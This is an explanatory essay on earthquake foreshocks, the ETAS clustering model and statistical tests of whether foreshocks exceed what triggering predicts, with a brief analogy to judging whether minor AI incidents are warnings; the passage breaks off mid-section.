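# Foreshocks known only in hindsight, and whether minor AI incidents can be read as warnings

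## What makes an earthquake a foreshock

A foreshock is an earthquake that comes shortly before a larger one in the same area. An earthquake can be called a foreshock only after the larger one happens, so the label can't help people judge whether a small earthquake means danger. For example, seismologists could identify the foreshocks of Japan's 2011 Tohoku earthquake, which killed nearly 20,000 people, only after it struck.

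At 11:45 on 9 March 2011 an earthquake of magnitude 7.3 struck off Sanriku, on the Pacific coast of northeastern Japan. (Magnitude measures an earthquake's size on a logarithmic scale, on which one unit is about 32 times the energy.) By 13:00 the Japan Meteorological Agency had counted four aftershocks that people could feel, the largest of magnitude 6.3. In its press release, *平成23年3月9日11時45分頃の三陸沖の地震について* (2011), the agency told residents of the places that had shaken hardest to stay alert for more aftershocks, but did not mention the possibility of a larger earthquake. The next day Japan's International Institute of Seismology and Earthquake Engineering uploaded a page titled *Off Sanriku Earthquake of March 9, 2011* (2011), which listed the magnitude 7.3 shock under the heading "Mainshock", correctly given what anyone knew that day.

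The Tohoku earthquake followed at 14:46 on 11 March, 51 hours after the first shock. The Japanese agency puts its magnitude at 9.0 and the United States Geological Survey (USGS) at 9.1, which means it released about 500 times as much energy as the earthquake two days earlier. The USGS's *M 7.7*, a page on one of the aftershocks, now describes the shock of 9 March as the first in a series of large foreshocks. It lay about 40 km from the epicentre of the great earthquake, and three more shocks above magnitude 6 came on the same day. The shock of 9 March became a foreshock because a larger earthquake followed it, although its seismograms had not changed.

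### Labels and windows

Seismologists work from a catalogue, a list of recorded earthquakes with the time, place and magnitude of each. Prabowo, Lippiello and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Number of Foreshocks Underestimated?*, write it as

$$C = \{(t_i, \mathbf{x}_i, m_i)\}, \qquad m_i \geq m_0,$$

where $m_0$ is the smallest magnitude in the list. (Every network misses some small earthquakes, so a catalogue is complete only above some magnitude.) There is no entry for the type of earthquake. Seismologists add that later, by grouping earthquakes that lie close together in time and space. The largest in a group is the mainshock, the ones before it are foreshocks and the ones after it are aftershocks. If no single earthquake stands out as the largest, the group is a swarm. "Foreshock" and "aftershock" are relative terms, as USGS's *What is the probability that an earthquake is a foreshock*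 puts it, and a new earthquake larger than all the earlier ones turns every one of them into a foreshock.

An earthquake can also be both an aftershock and a foreshock. The magnitude 6.8 shock off Sanriku on 10 March was a foreshock of the magnitude 9.0 earthquake. In a review of the month compiled afterwards, the Japan Meteorological Agency (2011) still lists it as the largest aftershock of the magnitude 7.3 earthquake.

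Defining "close together in time and space" means choosing a maximum distance and period. Helmstetter, Sornette and Grasso acknowledge in *Mainshocks are Aftershocks of Conditional Foreshocks* that the choice can be rather arbitrary. The studies they compare for counts of foreshocks and aftershocks use distances from 50 to 500 km and periods from 10 to 100 days. For the Tohoku earthquake, the USGS begins its foreshock series on 9 March, but the Japan Meteorological Agency's *Seismic Activities Off-shore of Sanriku (Before the Main Shock)* (2011) begins with a run of earthquakes from 13 February, the largest of magnitude 5.5, at almost the same place. Those February earthquakes count as foreshocks if the window is thirty days, but not if it is three.

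A tight enough distance limit would exclude even the magnitude 7.3. In *Analysis of Foreshock Sequences in California and Implications for Earthquake Triggering*, Shearer and Chen (2015) looked for foreshocks within 30 days and 5 km of the mainshock. That distance is reasonable for the Californian earthquakes of about magnitude 5 that they studied, but far too short for a magnitude 9, which breaks hundreds of kilometres of fault. No single distance suits both.

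The requirement that a foreshock be smaller than its mainshock can also distort foreshock counts. It excludes earlier earthquakes that were larger than the mainshock, and it excludes more of them when the mainshock is small. Large mainshocks then appear to have more foreshocks than small ones, and in simulations by Helmstetter and colleagues this pattern comes from the definition alone. They suggest instead counting any earthquake in the window before a chosen large one as a foreshock, even if it was the larger of the two.

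### How many earthquakes, and when

Two empirical laws describe most of what seismologists know about the numbers. The Gutenberg–Richter law says how quickly earthquakes become rarer with size. If a catalogue holds $N_0$ earthquakes of magnitude $m_0$ or more, the expected number of magnitude $M$ or more is

$$N(\geq M) = N_0 \, 10^{-b(M - m_0)}.$$

Zhuang and Sornette (2026), in *How to quantify earthquake predictability?*, give the same law as a probability density and note that its slope, the b-value, is often close to 1. With $b = 1$, a region with 10,000 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more should have about 100 of magnitude 6 or more. A lower b-value means that a larger share of earthquakes are large.

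The Omori law gives the rate of aftershocks at a time $t$ after the mainshock:

$$n(t) = \frac{K}{(t + c)^p}.$$

Here $K$ sets how many aftershocks the sequence produces, $c$ is a short delay (usually a small fraction of a day) and $p$ is near 1. Helmstetter and colleagues cite measured values of $p$ from 0.9 to 1.5. If $p = 1$ and the rate is 100 aftershocks a day one day after the mainshock, it will fall to about 10 a day after ten days and about one a day after a hundred days.

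This law has a mirror image for foreshocks, in which the rate rises as $1/(t_c - t)^{p'}$ towards the mainshock at time $t_c$. Seismologists see this pattern only when they align many sequences by the time of their mainshocks and add them together. A single sequence has a few foreshocks at best, and they come irregularly. The formula also depends on $t_c$, the time a forecaster is trying to predict.

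The Gutenberg–Richter law does offer a way around fixed windows. Sorting a catalogue into independent earthquakes and related groups is called declustering, and one common method computes a "distance" between each earthquake $j$ and every earlier earthquake $i$:

$$\eta_{ij} = \tau_{ij} \, r_{ij}^{D} \, 10^{-b m_i},$$

where $\tau_{ij}$ is the time between them, $r_{ij}$ is the distance on the ground, $D$ describes how epicentres spread over the map and $m_i$ is the magnitude of the earlier one. A small $\eta$ means that the two are closer than chance would explain. The method links each earthquake to the earlier one with the smallest $\eta$, provided that it falls below a cut-off, and the links build up into groups.

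Prabowo and colleagues tested the formula using the magnitude of the later earthquake instead of the earlier one. Take a magnitude 3 followed by a magnitude 5, with $b = 1$. The last factor drops from $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-5}$, so the pair becomes a hundred times closer by this measure and is more likely to pass the same cut-off. In simulated catalogues, where the true relations are known, the standard version missed many small foreshocks and the reversed version missed fewer. The reversed version also found more foreshocks in several magnitude classes in the real catalogue for southern California. Nobody can check which count is right for the real catalogue, because no instrument records which earthquake triggered which.

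### Forward probability and retrospective share

The share of large earthquakes that had foreshocks is very different from the chance that a small earthquake will lead to a large one. Someone who reads that the first figure is 40% may mistake it for the second.

Suppose that a region has had 10,000 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more, and that 100 of these were of magnitude 6 or more. Suppose also that 40 of the 100 large ones had exactly one foreshock each. The retrospective share, the fraction of large events that small ones preceded, is 40 out of 100, or 40%. The forward probability, the chance that a given earthquake in the catalogue will lead to a large one, is 40 out of 10,000, or 0.4%. (Taking the 100 large ones out of the 10,000 barely changes this.) In general, with one foreshock per large event,

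$$\text{forward probability} = \text{retrospective share} \times \frac{\text{number of large events}}{\text{number of small events}},$$

and the Gutenberg–Richter law makes the last fraction tiny whenever "large" is much larger than "small".

The real figures show the same gap. According to an older USGS text preserved in the American Geosciences Institute's *Geoscience FAQ*, about 6% of earthquakes in California turn out to be foreshocks, while about half of the state's biggest earthquakes had them. The USGS now puts the worldwide chance that an earthquake will be followed by a larger one nearby within a week at about 5%.

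That 5% is higher than the invented 0.4% because it counts any larger earthquake, and most of those are only slightly larger. The earthquake on 9 March 2011 was a magnitude 7.3. If $b = 1$ and the law holds at the largest magnitudes, about 1.6% of earthquakes above 7.3 exceed it by 1.8 units or more. Multiplying by 5% gives a chance of roughly 1 in 1,300 that an earthquake of magnitude 9.1 or more would follow within the week. Real forecasts would use local data, but those were not alarming either. The USGS counts nine earlier earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more along the Japan Trench since 1973, and none had been followed by a magnitude 9. An official who expected only aftershocks on 9 March would have been wrong, but aftershocks alone were the more likely outcome.

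The share of mainshocks found in hindsight to have had foreshocks varies widely between studies. Helmstetter and colleagues report 10% to 40% across regional and worldwide catalogues. Shearer and Chen found at least one foreshock before 53% of their isolated Californian mainshocks, after excluding swarms and pairs of similar size. In *Pervasive Foreshock Activity Across Southern California*, Trugman and Ross (2019) used a new catalogue with far more small earthquakes than the region's standard one, and found foreshocks before 72% of mainshocks of magnitude 4 or more between 2008 and 2017. The same test on the standard catalogue gives 46%.

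Some of this increase comes from better detection, which can raise the share of mainshocks with foreshocks even when the extra earthquakes it finds are unrelated to the mainshocks. Imagine a place where earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more strike at random, on average once every 200 days. About 10% of 20-day windows will contain at least one. If new instruments lower the detection limit to magnitude 2, they will record ten times as many earthquakes, and 63% of windows will contain at least one. At magnitude 1, practically all windows will. Practically any mainshock there would then appear to have foreshocks, although small earthquakes would be just as likely to precede a randomly chosen date.

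To account for this, Trugman and Ross counted a mainshock only if the activity before it was well above the local background rate. But what counts as "well above" is also a choice. In *On the statistical significance of foreshock sequences in Southern California*, Van den Ende and Ampuero (2020) repeated the analysis with a different statistical test and found raised activity before 15 of the 46 mainshocks, or 33%. Once they allowed the background rate to vary over time, it could account for all but 18% of the foreshock sequences they analysed. So changing the analysis alone lowers the share for one region and one decade from 72% to 33% or less.

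### When a small earthquake is a warning

The date out of a hat points to what is missing from a retrospective share, which is how often the same thing happens when no large earthquake is coming. The likelihood ratio puts the two together:

$$\text{LR} = \frac{P(\text{observation} \mid \text{large event coming})}{P(\text{observation} \mid \text{none coming})}.$$

By Bayes' rule, the odds of a large event after the observation are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio.

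Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of a magnitude 6 in some district in the coming week is 1 in 1,000, and that 40% of such earthquakes have a magnitude 4 in the week before. A magnitude 4 has just happened. If 40% of ordinary weeks also have one, the ratio is 1 and the chance of a magnitude 6 is still 1 in 1,000, so the small earthquake is no warning. If only 2% of ordinary weeks have one, the ratio is 20 and the chance rises to about 1 in 50, although the retrospective share is still 40%.

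Real earthquakes are much closer to the second case, because they cluster. Helmstetter and colleagues measured the share of large earthquakes that an alarm catches divided by the share of time that the alarm is on, which is very similar to the likelihood ratio. An alarm that goes off at random scores 1. They used simulated catalogues from ETAS, a statistical model in which every earthquake can trigger others and foreshocks are ordinary earthquakes. An alarm that went off when the rate of earthquakes was high was on for 0.16% of the time and caught 20% of the shocks of magnitude 6 or more, a score of well over 100.

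So a small earthquake can raise the odds of a large one without being special in any way. To find out whether foreshocks have a feature that other small earthquakes lack, researchers have to compare small earthquakes that were followed by large ones with those that weren't. In the first invented region, any given earthquake has a 0.4% chance of being a foreshock. An earthquake with a feature equally common in both groups still has a 0.4% chance. If the feature is three times as common among foreshocks, the chance rises to about 1.2%.

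Seismologists disagree about whether to expect foreshocks to differ from other earthquakes. The cascade hypothesis holds that foreshocks are ordinary earthquakes, one of which happened to trigger a larger one. The preparatory hypothesis holds that foreshocks are produced by a process already leading to the mainshock, such as slow slip along the fault. Kamogawa, Nanjo and colleagues (2019) describe a practical difference in *Nucleation and Cascade Features of Earthquake Mainshock Statistically Explored from Foreshock Seismicity*. If a preparation zone exists and its size is related to the size of the coming rupture, then the mainshock's magnitude could in principle be estimated in advance. If the mainshock instead grows like a run of falling dominoes, such an estimate is practically impossible, because nothing at the start determines how large it will become. Prabowo and colleagues note that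 both hypotheses can reproduce many of the observed statistics, and that a real sequence may involve some of each.

The same difficulty may arise with artificial intelligence. An AI system causes minor harm, or nearly causes serious harm, and people argue over whether it was a warning. If a disaster of the same kind follows, people will remember the incident as a warning they ignored, and if none does, probably as a glitch. As with a foreshock, the label would then depend only on what followed. To call the incident a warning any earlier, someone would have to know how often similar failures happen without a disaster following.

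## The clustering model that treats every earthquake alike

The Epidemic-Type Aftershock Sequence (ETAS) model, which the statistician Yosihiko Ogata published in 1988, puts the cascade hypothesis in exact mathematical form. It is called "epidemic" because triggering spreads from one earthquake to the next like an infection. Foreshocks in ETAS are ordinary earthquakes, so if its simulated catalogues still show the patterns that seismologists find before real mainshocks, those patterns are not evidence that foreshocks are special. Zhuang and Sornette describe ETAS as the strongest established benchmark for new earthquake forecasting models.

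### The rules

The model is easiest to follow as a recipe for a simulated catalogue.

Background earthquakes result from plate motion slowly loading faults and are independent of earlier earthquakes. They occur at random, at an average rate $\mu(\mathbf{x})$ that may vary from place to place.

Each background earthquake can then trigger others. The average number that it triggers directly depends only on its magnitude $m$:

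$$\kappa(m) = K_0 \, 10^{\alpha(m - m_0)}.$$

Here $m_0$ is the smallest magnitude in the model, $K_0$ is the average number of earthquakes that one of magnitude $m_0$ triggers, and $\alpha$ sets how fast the average number triggered grows with magnitude. If $\alpha = 0.8$, each added unit of magnitude multiplies that number by about 6.

The Omori law spreads these triggered earthquakes over time. ETAS uses it as a probability density:

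$$g(\tau) = \frac{p-1}{c}\left(1 + \frac{\tau}{c}\right)^{-p},$$

where $\tau$ is the time since the triggering earthquake, $c$ is the short delay and $p$ (which must be above 1 here) sets the speed of the decay. A similar formula spreads them over the map:

$$h(r; m) = \frac{q-1}{\pi d_m}\left(1 + \frac{r^2}{d_m}\right)^{-q}, \qquad d_m = d \, 10^{\gamma(m - m_0)}.$$

Here $r$ is the distance from the triggering earthquake, and $q$ sets how quickly the density falls with distance. The area $d_m$ is $d$ for the smallest earthquakes and grows with magnitude at a rate set by $\gamma$, because larger ruptures disturb larger regions.

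Last, the model draws a magnitude for each new earthquake from the Gutenberg–Richter law, with density

$$f(m) = b \ln(10) \, 10^{-b(m - m_0)}.$$

The size of the triggering earthquake doesn't affect this draw. A magnitude 3 can trigger a magnitude 7, but very rarely does. The new earthquakes then trigger others by the same rules until the chains die out.

Put together, the rules give the rate of earthquakes of magnitude $m$ at time $t$ and place $\mathbf{x}$, given everything that happened before:

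$$\lambda(t, \mathbf{x}, m) = \left[\mu(\mathbf{x}) + \sum_{i:\, t_i < t} \kappa(m_i) \, g(t - t_i) \, h(|\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{x}_i|; m_i)\right] f(m).$$

The sum runs over every earlier earthquake $i$, with time $t_i$, location $\mathbf{x}_i$ and magnitude $m_i$. Because the factor $f(m)$ is outside the bracket, past earthquakes affect how many come next, and when and where, but not how large each one is.

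### Why the chains must die out

The branching ratio $n$ is the average number of earthquakes that one earthquake triggers directly. To get it, take the number triggered at each magnitude, weight it by how common that magnitude is, and add up:

$$n = \int_{m_0}^{\infty} \kappa(m) f(m) \, dm = K_0 \, b \ln(10) \int_0^{\infty} 10^{-(b-\alpha)u} \, du = \frac{K_0 \, b}{b - \alpha},$$

where $u = m - m_0$. The integral is finite only if $\alpha$ is smaller than $b$. Otherwise the rare largest earthquakes would trigger so many others that the average had no limit, unless the model also set a maximum magnitude.

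One background earthquake triggers $n$ others on average, these trigger $n^2$, and so on. The average rate of all earthquakes is therefore

$$\mu(1 + n + n^2 + \dots) = \frac{\mu}{1 - n}.$$

With triggering, the total earthquake rate is twice the background rate when $n = 0.5$ and ten times the background rate when $n = 0.9$. At $n = 1$ or more, the series has no finite sum, so a region with a steady long-run rate must have a branching ratio below 1.

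*Predictability in the ETAS Model of Interacting Triggered Seismicity* points out that the ratio is also the share of all earthquakes that other earthquakes triggered. The number of direct aftershocks to expect from a particular earthquake depends on its magnitude, so it can differ from the ratio. Even when the ratio is low, a magnitude 7 earthquake can have dozens.

### A magnitude 5, worked through

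Prabowo and colleagues simulated their catalogues with parameters that earlier work had calibrated to southern California. The smallest magnitude is 3 and the b-value is 1.06. An earthquake of the smallest size directly triggers $K_0 = 0.038$ others on average, and this number grows with magnitude at the rate $\alpha = 0.8$. For the decay over time, $p$ is 1.27 and $c$ is 0.024. For the spread over the map, $\gamma$ is 0.85, $q$ is 1.506 and $d$ is 0.006. Suppose that a magnitude 5 has just happened. The average number of earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more that it triggers directly is

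$$0.038 \times 10^{0.8 \times 2} \approx 1.5.$$

Each of these exceeds magnitude 5 with probability $10^{-1.06 \times 2}$, or about 0.8%. Multiplying this probability by their expected number gives about 0.011 expected larger earthquakes. An expected number this small is nearly equal to the chance of at least one, so the magnitude 5 has roughly a 1% chance of directly triggering a larger earthquake.

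If $c$ is in days, as is usual, 64% of the directly triggered earthquakes occur within a day and 78% within a week. They also spread about seven times farther than those triggered by a magnitude 3.

The branching ratio is $0.038 \times 1.06 / 0.26$, or about 0.15, which is low compared with many published values. A fit to Californian earthquakes in *Embracing Data Incompleteness for Better Earthquake Forecasting* (2021) has a branching ratio of 0.94 with almost the same smallest magnitude, 3.1. The fit's b-value is about 1.01, and its $\alpha$, converted to the units used here, is about 0.45. These values imply a $K_0$ of about 0.52, and the same calculations then give the following results.

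| | Prabowo and colleagues | *Embracing Data Incompleteness for Better Earthquake Forecasting* |
|---|---|---|
| Branching ratio | 0.15 | 0.94 |
| Triggered directly by an earthquake of the smallest magnitude | 0.038 | 0.52 |
| Triggered directly by a magnitude 5 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| Triggered directly by a magnitude 7 | 60 | 29 |
| Chance that a triggered earthquake exceeds magnitude 5 | 0.8% | 1.2% |
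| Expected number larger than the magnitude 5 that triggered them | 0.011 | 0.044 |

In the 2021 fit, an earthquake of the smallest size triggers about 14 times as many others as it does under Prabowo and colleagues' values, while a magnitude 7 triggers only half as many. The branching ratio is six times higher because small earthquakes are so much more common that they dominate the average.

The table leaves out indirect triggering, which raises the average total by a factor of $1/(1-n)$. That factor is about 1.2 under Prabowo and colleagues' values but about 17 in the 2021 fit, where a few very long chains account for much of the average.

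Part of the disagreement over $n$ comes from how the background rate is modelled. *Is seismicity operating at a critical point?* (2020) fitted ETAS to three catalogues, first with a uniform background rate and then with one that varied by location. With a uniform rate, the branching ratio was close to 1 in all three. Letting the rate vary raised the overall background rate by factors of about 29, 3 and 16, and $n$ fell substantially. Earthquakes cluster along active faults whether or not they trigger one another, but a model with a uniform background counts all of that clustering as triggering. The 2021 fit lists a single background rate for California, so its $n$ of 0.94 may be too high.

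The ratio also seems to vary within California. *Objective Estimation of Spatially Variable Parameters of Epidemic Type Aftershock Sequence Model* (2017) found higher values around the Mendocino triple junction, where three plates meet off the northern coast, and lower ones along the creeping part of the San Andreas Fault. *Revisiting Seismicity Criticality* (2024) surveys published estimates and gives a range from 0 to 1.2 across the state. A value above 1 can't last, but it might hold in one place for a time.

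The smallest magnitude in the catalogue also affects the estimated branching ratio, although it can't explain the gap between 0.15 and 0.94. If an unrecorded earthquake links two recorded ones, a fit may count the later one as background. Earthquakes far too small for any ordinary catalogue may well trigger others. *Constraints on the Size of the Smallest Triggering Earthquake* finds that if triggering extends down to magnitude −1.8, the true branching ratio must be at least 0.6.

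These choices change how many foreshocks the model produces. The USGS puts the chance that an earthquake will be followed by a larger one nearby within a week at about 5%. With Prabowo and colleagues' values, a magnitude 5 has only about a 1% chance of triggering a larger earthquake, even counting all later time. With the 2021 fit, the chance is about 4%. The comparison is rough because the ETAS figures cover only direct triggering. Seismologists dispute whether ETAS yields enough foreshocks, and the answer depends partly on whose parameters they use.

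### How selection makes activity speed up

A mainshock in ETAS has no preparation phase. Yet if someone selects the large earthquakes in a simulated catalogue and looks back, activity appears, on average, to accelerate before them. Helmstetter and colleagues explain this with a random walk.

If thousands of people each toss a fair coin 100 times, moving a step forward for heads and a step back for tails, their average position stays near zero. But among those who finish exactly 20 steps ahead, the average position climbs steadily from 0 to 20, reaching 10 halfway through. Their coins were fair too, and the climb appears only because everyone who finished elsewhere was left out.

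Choosing the histories that ended in a large earthquake has the same effect. Recent earthquakes make another earthquake of any size more likely, so histories that end in a large one tend to have had more activity just beforehand.

The acceleration in the worked example comes from combining many sequences. The example includes only large earthquakes that another earthquake triggered directly, and measures the time between each one and its trigger. With Prabowo and colleagues' values, 64% of these triggers came in the last day before the large earthquake, compared with about 2.5% a day over the six days before that and 0.3% a day over the rest of the month. Plotted together, the triggers look like accelerating activity, but each large earthquake had only one trigger, so no individual sequence accelerated.

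This is the Omori law reversed in time, and it produces the inverse Omori law for foreshocks, $1/(t_c - t)^{p'}$, in ETAS. Indirect triggering makes both the build-up and the decay more gradual. If the exponent for direct triggering is $1 + \theta$ and $\alpha$ is below $b/2$, Helmstetter and colleagues derive an exponent of $1 - \theta$ for the whole aftershock sequence and $1 - 2\theta$ for foreshocks, at times not too far from the mainshock. With $\theta = 0.2$, these are 0.8 and 0.6. Both exponents rise for larger $\alpha$, but in their simulations the foreshock exponent is still no larger than the aftershock exponent.

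### The test on southern California

ETAS draws each magnitude without regard to past earthquakes, so it predicts that the average build-up before a magnitude 7 should be no greater than before a magnitude 3. This prediction could easily have failed, because large earthquakes should have more foreshocks if they need a larger preparation zone.

Helmstetter and Sornette tested this in *Foreshocks Explained by Cascades of Triggered Seismicity* (2003), using the southern California catalogue for 1932 to 2000, which holds more than 22,000 earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more. They sorted mainshocks by magnitude, collected the earthquakes within 50 km of each one during the year before and the year after, and lined up the sequences by the time of the mainshock.

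They counted foreshocks in two ways. Type I foreshocks fit the usual definition, and type II foreshocks are any earlier earthquakes in the window, including larger ones. Type II gives the fairer test because it avoids the bias built into the usual definition.

The averaged rate rose towards the mainshock roughly as the inverse of the remaining time, and the aftershock rate declined with about the same exponent, close to 1. Individual sequences did not follow this pattern. For example, the magnitude 7.3 Landers earthquake of 1992 came 66 days after the magnitude 6.1 Joshua Tree earthquake, and activity in between rose and fell as aftershocks set off further bursts.

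Helmstetter and Sornette report that the type II foreshock rate did not depend on mainshock magnitude from 3 to 7. Their counts support this only loosely, with about 106 earlier earthquakes per mainshock of magnitude 3 to 3.5 and about 40 per mainshock above magnitude 6. There were only 47 of these large mainshocks, so a few sequences could shift the average considerably. Still, the large mainshocks had fewer earlier earthquakes, whereas a larger preparation zone would have produced more. The number of aftershocks did rise with magnitude, from about 4 per mainshock in the smallest class to about 200 above magnitude 6.

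Type II counts include many small "mainshocks" that are aftershocks of an earlier large earthquake, as are many of their "foreshocks". Such pairs can produce an apparent acceleration even if neither earthquake triggered the other. Helmstetter and Sornette argue that these pairs are a minority, because in realistic ETAS models few aftershocks come directly from the original mainshock after the first few days. Type I foreshocks, which exclude most of these cases, show the same acceleration. Their number increases slowly with mainshock size, as it also does in simulated ETAS catalogues.

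The model did less well on magnitudes. Large earthquakes trigger more earthquakes than small ones, so ETAS predicts that foreshocks will include an unusually high share of large ones. This adds a second Gutenberg–Richter term to the formula, with a predicted slope of $b - \alpha$, or about $0.2 \pm 0.2$. The catalogue did show an extra share of large foreshocks that grew as the mainshock approached, but with a slope of $0.6 \pm 0.1$. Helmstetter and Sornette attribute the mismatch to missing small earthquakes and limited data. Their explanation is plausible, since simulated catalogues without those problems match the formula well, but on the real data ETAS correctly predicted only the increase in large foreshocks, not its slope.

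They also saw foreshocks move closer to the mainshock over time, as ETAS predicts, but concluded that this was probably an artefact of background earthquakes.

### Foreshocks as triggers of unusually large aftershocks

If foreshocks trigger their mainshocks the same way mainshocks trigger aftershocks, the number of aftershocks worldwide should determine the number of foreshocks. Felzer, Abercrombie and Ekström (2004) tested this in *A Common Origin for Aftershocks, Foreshocks, and Multiplets*, assuming that $b$ and $\alpha$ are both 1. (Multiplets are earthquakes of similar size that occur close together.)

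The prediction follows from the Gutenberg–Richter law alone. For every triggered earthquake larger than its trigger, there should be 10 with a magnitude of at least the trigger's minus 1, and about 2.5 with a magnitude of at least the trigger's minus 0.4. About 7.5 should therefore be between 0.4 and 1 unit smaller than the trigger. Felzer and colleagues counted only earthquakes in this range as aftershocks, because worldwide catalogues miss many smaller ones. Foreshocks should then be $1/7.5$, or 0.134, times as common as aftershocks.

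Worldwide data for 1976 to 2001 showed 0.202 aftershocks per mainshock within two days. From that rate, the model predicts 0.0271 foreshocks per mainshock. The measured figure was 0.0238, well within the margin of error of about 0.01. The agreement was much looser for individual regions. Regions with more aftershocks tended to have more foreshocks, but the correlation was only 0.46 across 13 regions, each with few foreshocks.

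California's catalogue allowed a sharper test because it includes far smaller earthquakes. Using about 100,000 earthquakes of magnitude 2.2 or more, Felzer and colleagues plotted how often one earthquake triggered another against the difference in their sizes. The curve ran straight through the point where the second earthquake becomes the larger one. If a separate process produced foreshocks, the curve might have had a kink there.

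They then tested the main rival explanation, that the early stages of the mainshock itself set off the foreshocks. They reasoned that a larger mainshock would have a larger early stage, which would produce larger foreshocks, more of them, or foreshocks over a wider area. In California, neither the size, the number nor the area of foreshocks increased with mainshock size. Mainshock size had a correlation of 0.07 with the number of foreshocks across 137 mainshocks, and −0.06 with the radius of the foreshock area across 88 sequences. The radius did increase with the size of the largest foreshock, as expected if that foreshock triggered many of the others.

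These results are strong evidence against a preparation process that is larger before larger earthquakes, but weaker evidence against one that starts in much the same way before small and large earthquakes. Felzer and colleagues argue that the second kind of process can't be right, since foreshocks would then often be larger than their mainshocks. That argument holds only if the process directly controls how large the foreshocks are.

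Physical evidence also counted against the clustering model. Dodge and colleagues (1995, 1996) calculated that the foreshocks in several Californian sequences had not raised the stress at the point where the mainshock began. Felzer and colleagues reply that similar calculations fail to link up to 30–40% of ordinary aftershocks to their mainshocks. They add that a later study of the Joshua Tree sequence reversed the original result by using a more realistic shape for the largest foreshock's rupture. The stress calculations are therefore a weak test, but that doesn't mean those foreshocks triggered their mainshocks.

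### Why the largest aftershock is usually much smaller

Under Båth's law, the largest aftershock is on average 1.2 magnitude units smaller than its mainshock, whatever the mainshock's size. This seems at first to show that mainshocks are special, because the gap is surprisingly wide if one law governs all magnitudes. The two largest of many independent draws from the Gutenberg–Richter law differ by only $1/(b \ln 10)$ on average, which is about 0.43 when $b = 1$.

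Helmstetter and Sornette, in *Båth's law Derived from the Gutenberg-Richter law and from Aftershock Properties*, trace the wider gap to how seismologists choose the two earthquakes. The mainshock may be the largest of everything in the catalogue, whereas the largest aftershock has to come from the much smaller group near it in time and space. If the catalogue has $N$ earthquakes and $N_a$ of them are aftershocks of the largest one, the expected gap is roughly

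$$\Delta m \approx \frac{1}{b} \log_{10} \frac{N}{N_a}.$$

With $b = 1$, a gap of 1.2 means that about one earthquake in 16 is in the aftershock group.

For mainshocks in general they used ETAS simulations. When they counted every earthquake that a mainshock triggered, directly or indirectly, the average magnitude gap was about 0.7. They then applied the usual rules, which limit aftershocks to a window and discard any mainshock that triggered something larger and so turned out to be a foreshock. The gap widened to about 1.2 over a broad range of magnitudes. According to Zhuang and Sornette, the probability distribution of the largest earthquake descended from a given one determines, in ETAS, both the gap in Båth's law and the chance that the given earthquake is a foreshock.

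The simulations match Båth's law only when $\alpha$ is between about 0.8 and 1. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the gap grows too quickly with mainshock size, and *Distribution of the Largest Aftershocks in Branching Models of Triggered Seismicity* also rules out low values mathematically. This is a problem for the 2021 California fit, whose $\alpha$ is only 0.45. But a catalogue can have more foreshocks than the first worked example without a low $\alpha$. One of the settings that reproduced Båth's law had $n = 0.76$, $\alpha = 0.8$, $b = 1$ and a smallest magnitude of 2. There, a magnitude 5 directly triggers about 38 earthquakes, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding magnitude 5. The expected number of larger earthquakes is therefore 0.038, more than three times the 0.011 found earlier.

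### More likely, but no easier to size

If ETAS is right, small earthquakes carry no information about how large the next one will be. Helmstetter and Sornette conclude that large earthquakes are no easier to predict from their build-up than small ones. Felzer and colleagues go further and doubt that seismologists will ever forecast large earthquakes by recognising foreshock sequences in progress.

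Both conclusions depend on the rule that magnitudes are independent, which researchers are still testing. According to Zhuang and Sornette, versions of ETAS that let a triggered earthquake's magnitude depend on its trigger's have done better than the standard model in some forecasting experiments on past data. But seismic networks miss many small earthquakes just after a large one, which can make magnitudes look related when they aren't. Two recent studies using neural networks disagree. Zhan and colleagues (2026) found no significant dependence in Californian catalogues once they allowed for the missing earthquakes, while Berman and colleagues (2026) found that magnitudes do depend on what came before. Zhuang and Sornette disagree with each other about some of the evidence, but they think a strong and useful dependence is unlikely and can't rule out a subtle one.

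Even if magnitudes are independent, an earthquake can still serve as a warning, because it triggers others and each has a chance of being large. Suppose a district normally has one earthquake of magnitude 3 or more every 100 days, and use Prabowo and colleagues' values again. About 0.07% of these earthquakes reach magnitude 6, so the chance of one that large on an ordinary day is about 1 in 150,000. In the day after a magnitude 5, the expected number of earthquakes rises from 0.01 to about 0.97, counting direct triggering only. The share that reach magnitude 6 is still 0.07%, but the chance of one that day is about 1 in 1,600. Public forecasts rely on this kind of increase. Here it is nearly a hundredfold, but no magnitude 6 will follow on more than 99.9% of such days.

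## Testing whether foreshocks are more common than clustering predicts

ETAS produces foreshocks through ordinary triggering, but it may produce too few. If real mainshocks have more foreshocks than ETAS predicts, something else must cause some of them, perhaps the kind of process the preparatory hypothesis describes. Seismologists test this by simulating catalogues with ETAS and comparing the number of foreshocks in them with the number in the real catalogue. Several such studies have found a surplus in the real catalogue, but seismologists disagree about whether it is genuine or results from the design of the test.

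### How the test works and how it can go wrong

A researcher picks a catalogue and a magnitude above which it should be complete, fits ETAS to it, and simulates many artificial catalogues from the fitted model. The researcher then searches the real and artificial catalogues for foreshocks, using the same definition for both so that an arbitrary window, such as three days and 10 km, shouldn't create a surplus by itself. If only 10 of 1,000 simulated catalogues have at least as many foreshocks as the real one, the p-value is 0.01, so a surplus this large would be rare if the model were right.

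If the smallest magnitude included in the test is too low, the catalogue will have gaps, but if it is too high, few foreshocks remain and the test may miss a real surplus. In *Foreshocks and Their Potential Deviation from General Seismicity*, Seif, Zechar and colleagues (2019) argue that the minimum was too high in a 2011 comparison by Marzocchi and Zhuang, who used only earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more and concluded that ETAS described foreshocks well.

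Even a catalogue that is complete on ordinary days has gaps just after a large earthquake, because its waves drown out smaller ones. Lippiello, Godano and de Arcangelis (2019), in *The Relevance of Foreshocks in Earthquake Triggering*, describe the detection limit $\tau$ seconds after an earthquake of magnitude $M$ as

$$m_x = M - \psi \log_{10} \tau - \Delta m.$$

In the simulations, $\psi$ is 0.75, $\Delta m$ is 0.8, and the network detects half of the earthquakes of magnitude $m_x$. After a magnitude 7 earthquake, $m_x$ is about 4.9 at one minute, 3.5 at one hour and 2.5 at one day.

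These gaps can produce a false surplus of foreshocks. When many aftershocks are missing, the fitted model underestimates how many others each earthquake triggers. The simulated catalogues then have too little clustering and too few foreshocks, so the real catalogue seems to have too many by comparison.

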